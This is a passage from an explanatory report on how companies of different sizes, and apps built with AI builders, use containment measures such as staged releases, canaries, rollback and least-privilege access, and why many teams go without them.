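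Developers at Microsoft have asked for limits on access, mainly for the AI tools they work with. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 860 of them gave in July 2025 about where they did and didn't want AI to help. Across the tools they described, the developers wanted explicit limits on authority, least-privilege access, and earlier quality checks, while somebody is still writing the change. The answers come from one company and record what developers want, not what they use.

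### Large operators, ordinary companies and AI-built apps

Google, AWS, Slack and Cloudflare have all published accounts of staged releases, cells or other separations in regular use. Even these companies don't apply them to everything, as the outages caused by Google's quota policy and Cloudflare's bot file showed. Both companies could truthfully have said in a survey that they stage their releases, so a better measure would be the share of all changes, including changes to settings and data, that pass through the stages.

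Ordinary companies differ widely. DORA sorted its respondents into seven groups, and the two that combined fast releases with stable ones made up about 40%. Another 10% had trouble with almost everything DORA measured. The CircleCI data in the O'Reilly article suggest that a few busy teams account for much of the recent growth in code. Total activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main codebase fell by 7% for the median team.

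DORA reports that 90% of organisations have adopted platform engineering, in which one group builds shared tools that other teams use to test, release and run their software. (The same summary also gives the figure as 94%.) Such a group can give every team the same boundaries. If the shop were part of a larger company, a platform group could build the merge gate, the canary and the rollback once for everyone. Neither figure measures how many platforms include these things.

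DORA found that better platforms went with better performance but less stable releases. It suggests that teams take more risks when the platform makes it "fast and cheap to recover", as its corrected text puts it. Containment is supposed to let teams take more risks, but this also means that more faults reach the boundaries. A company that relaxes its checks because it has good rollback will lose more when a fault does something that rollback can't reverse, such as leaking an address.

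Apps made with AI builders often have far fewer layers. Row-level policies may be their data's only protection, and Palmer found inadequate ones in about a tenth of the Lovable projects he scanned. No figure was found for how many such apps have canaries, separate database roles or backups the app can't reach. Their makers may not know these protections exist, and depend on whatever the AI builder and the hosting company provide.

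### Why teams go without

The evidence on why teams lack these boundaries comes mostly from case studies and engineers' advice, not from surveys that count the reasons.

Older systems are one obstacle. In the foreword to DORA's report, Gene Kim describes a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams whose software was only loosely connected to other systems became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied closely to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. Google Cloud (2025) reports the same pattern across its survey. These results concern productivity, not damage, but close ties also make a system hard to divide into compartments, because each part relies on details of the others.

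Teams with unstable old systems may also have little time to improve them. In DORA's "legacy bottleneck" group, which includes 11% of respondents, frequent failures create a steady flow of unplanned repairs. These teams would probably benefit most from containment, but they would have to build it while keeping up with those repairs.

Even in newer systems, cells, feature flags and merge gates take work to maintain. Rollback can also be unpopular. Josh Nykamp, an engineering director at the gambling company DraftKings, told Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that engineers take pride in seeing their code released, and that morale falls if the company keeps rolling it back. A team may decide that its canary isn't worth keeping if it hears only about the good releases the canary delayed, and never about the bad ones it stopped.

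Small teams are nearly absent from the surveys of managers. In New Relic's sample, 92% of organisations had at least 500 employees, and Undo approached only large companies. Some boundaries work poorly for small teams. A developer who works alone has no colleague to approve changes to protected files, and a shop with few orders learns little from a 2% canary. Other boundaries, such as the 20% cap or a separate database role, take only a few lines, but someone has to know they are needed. Safer defaults, such as Supabase's, help most here because they work even for developers who don't know they need them.
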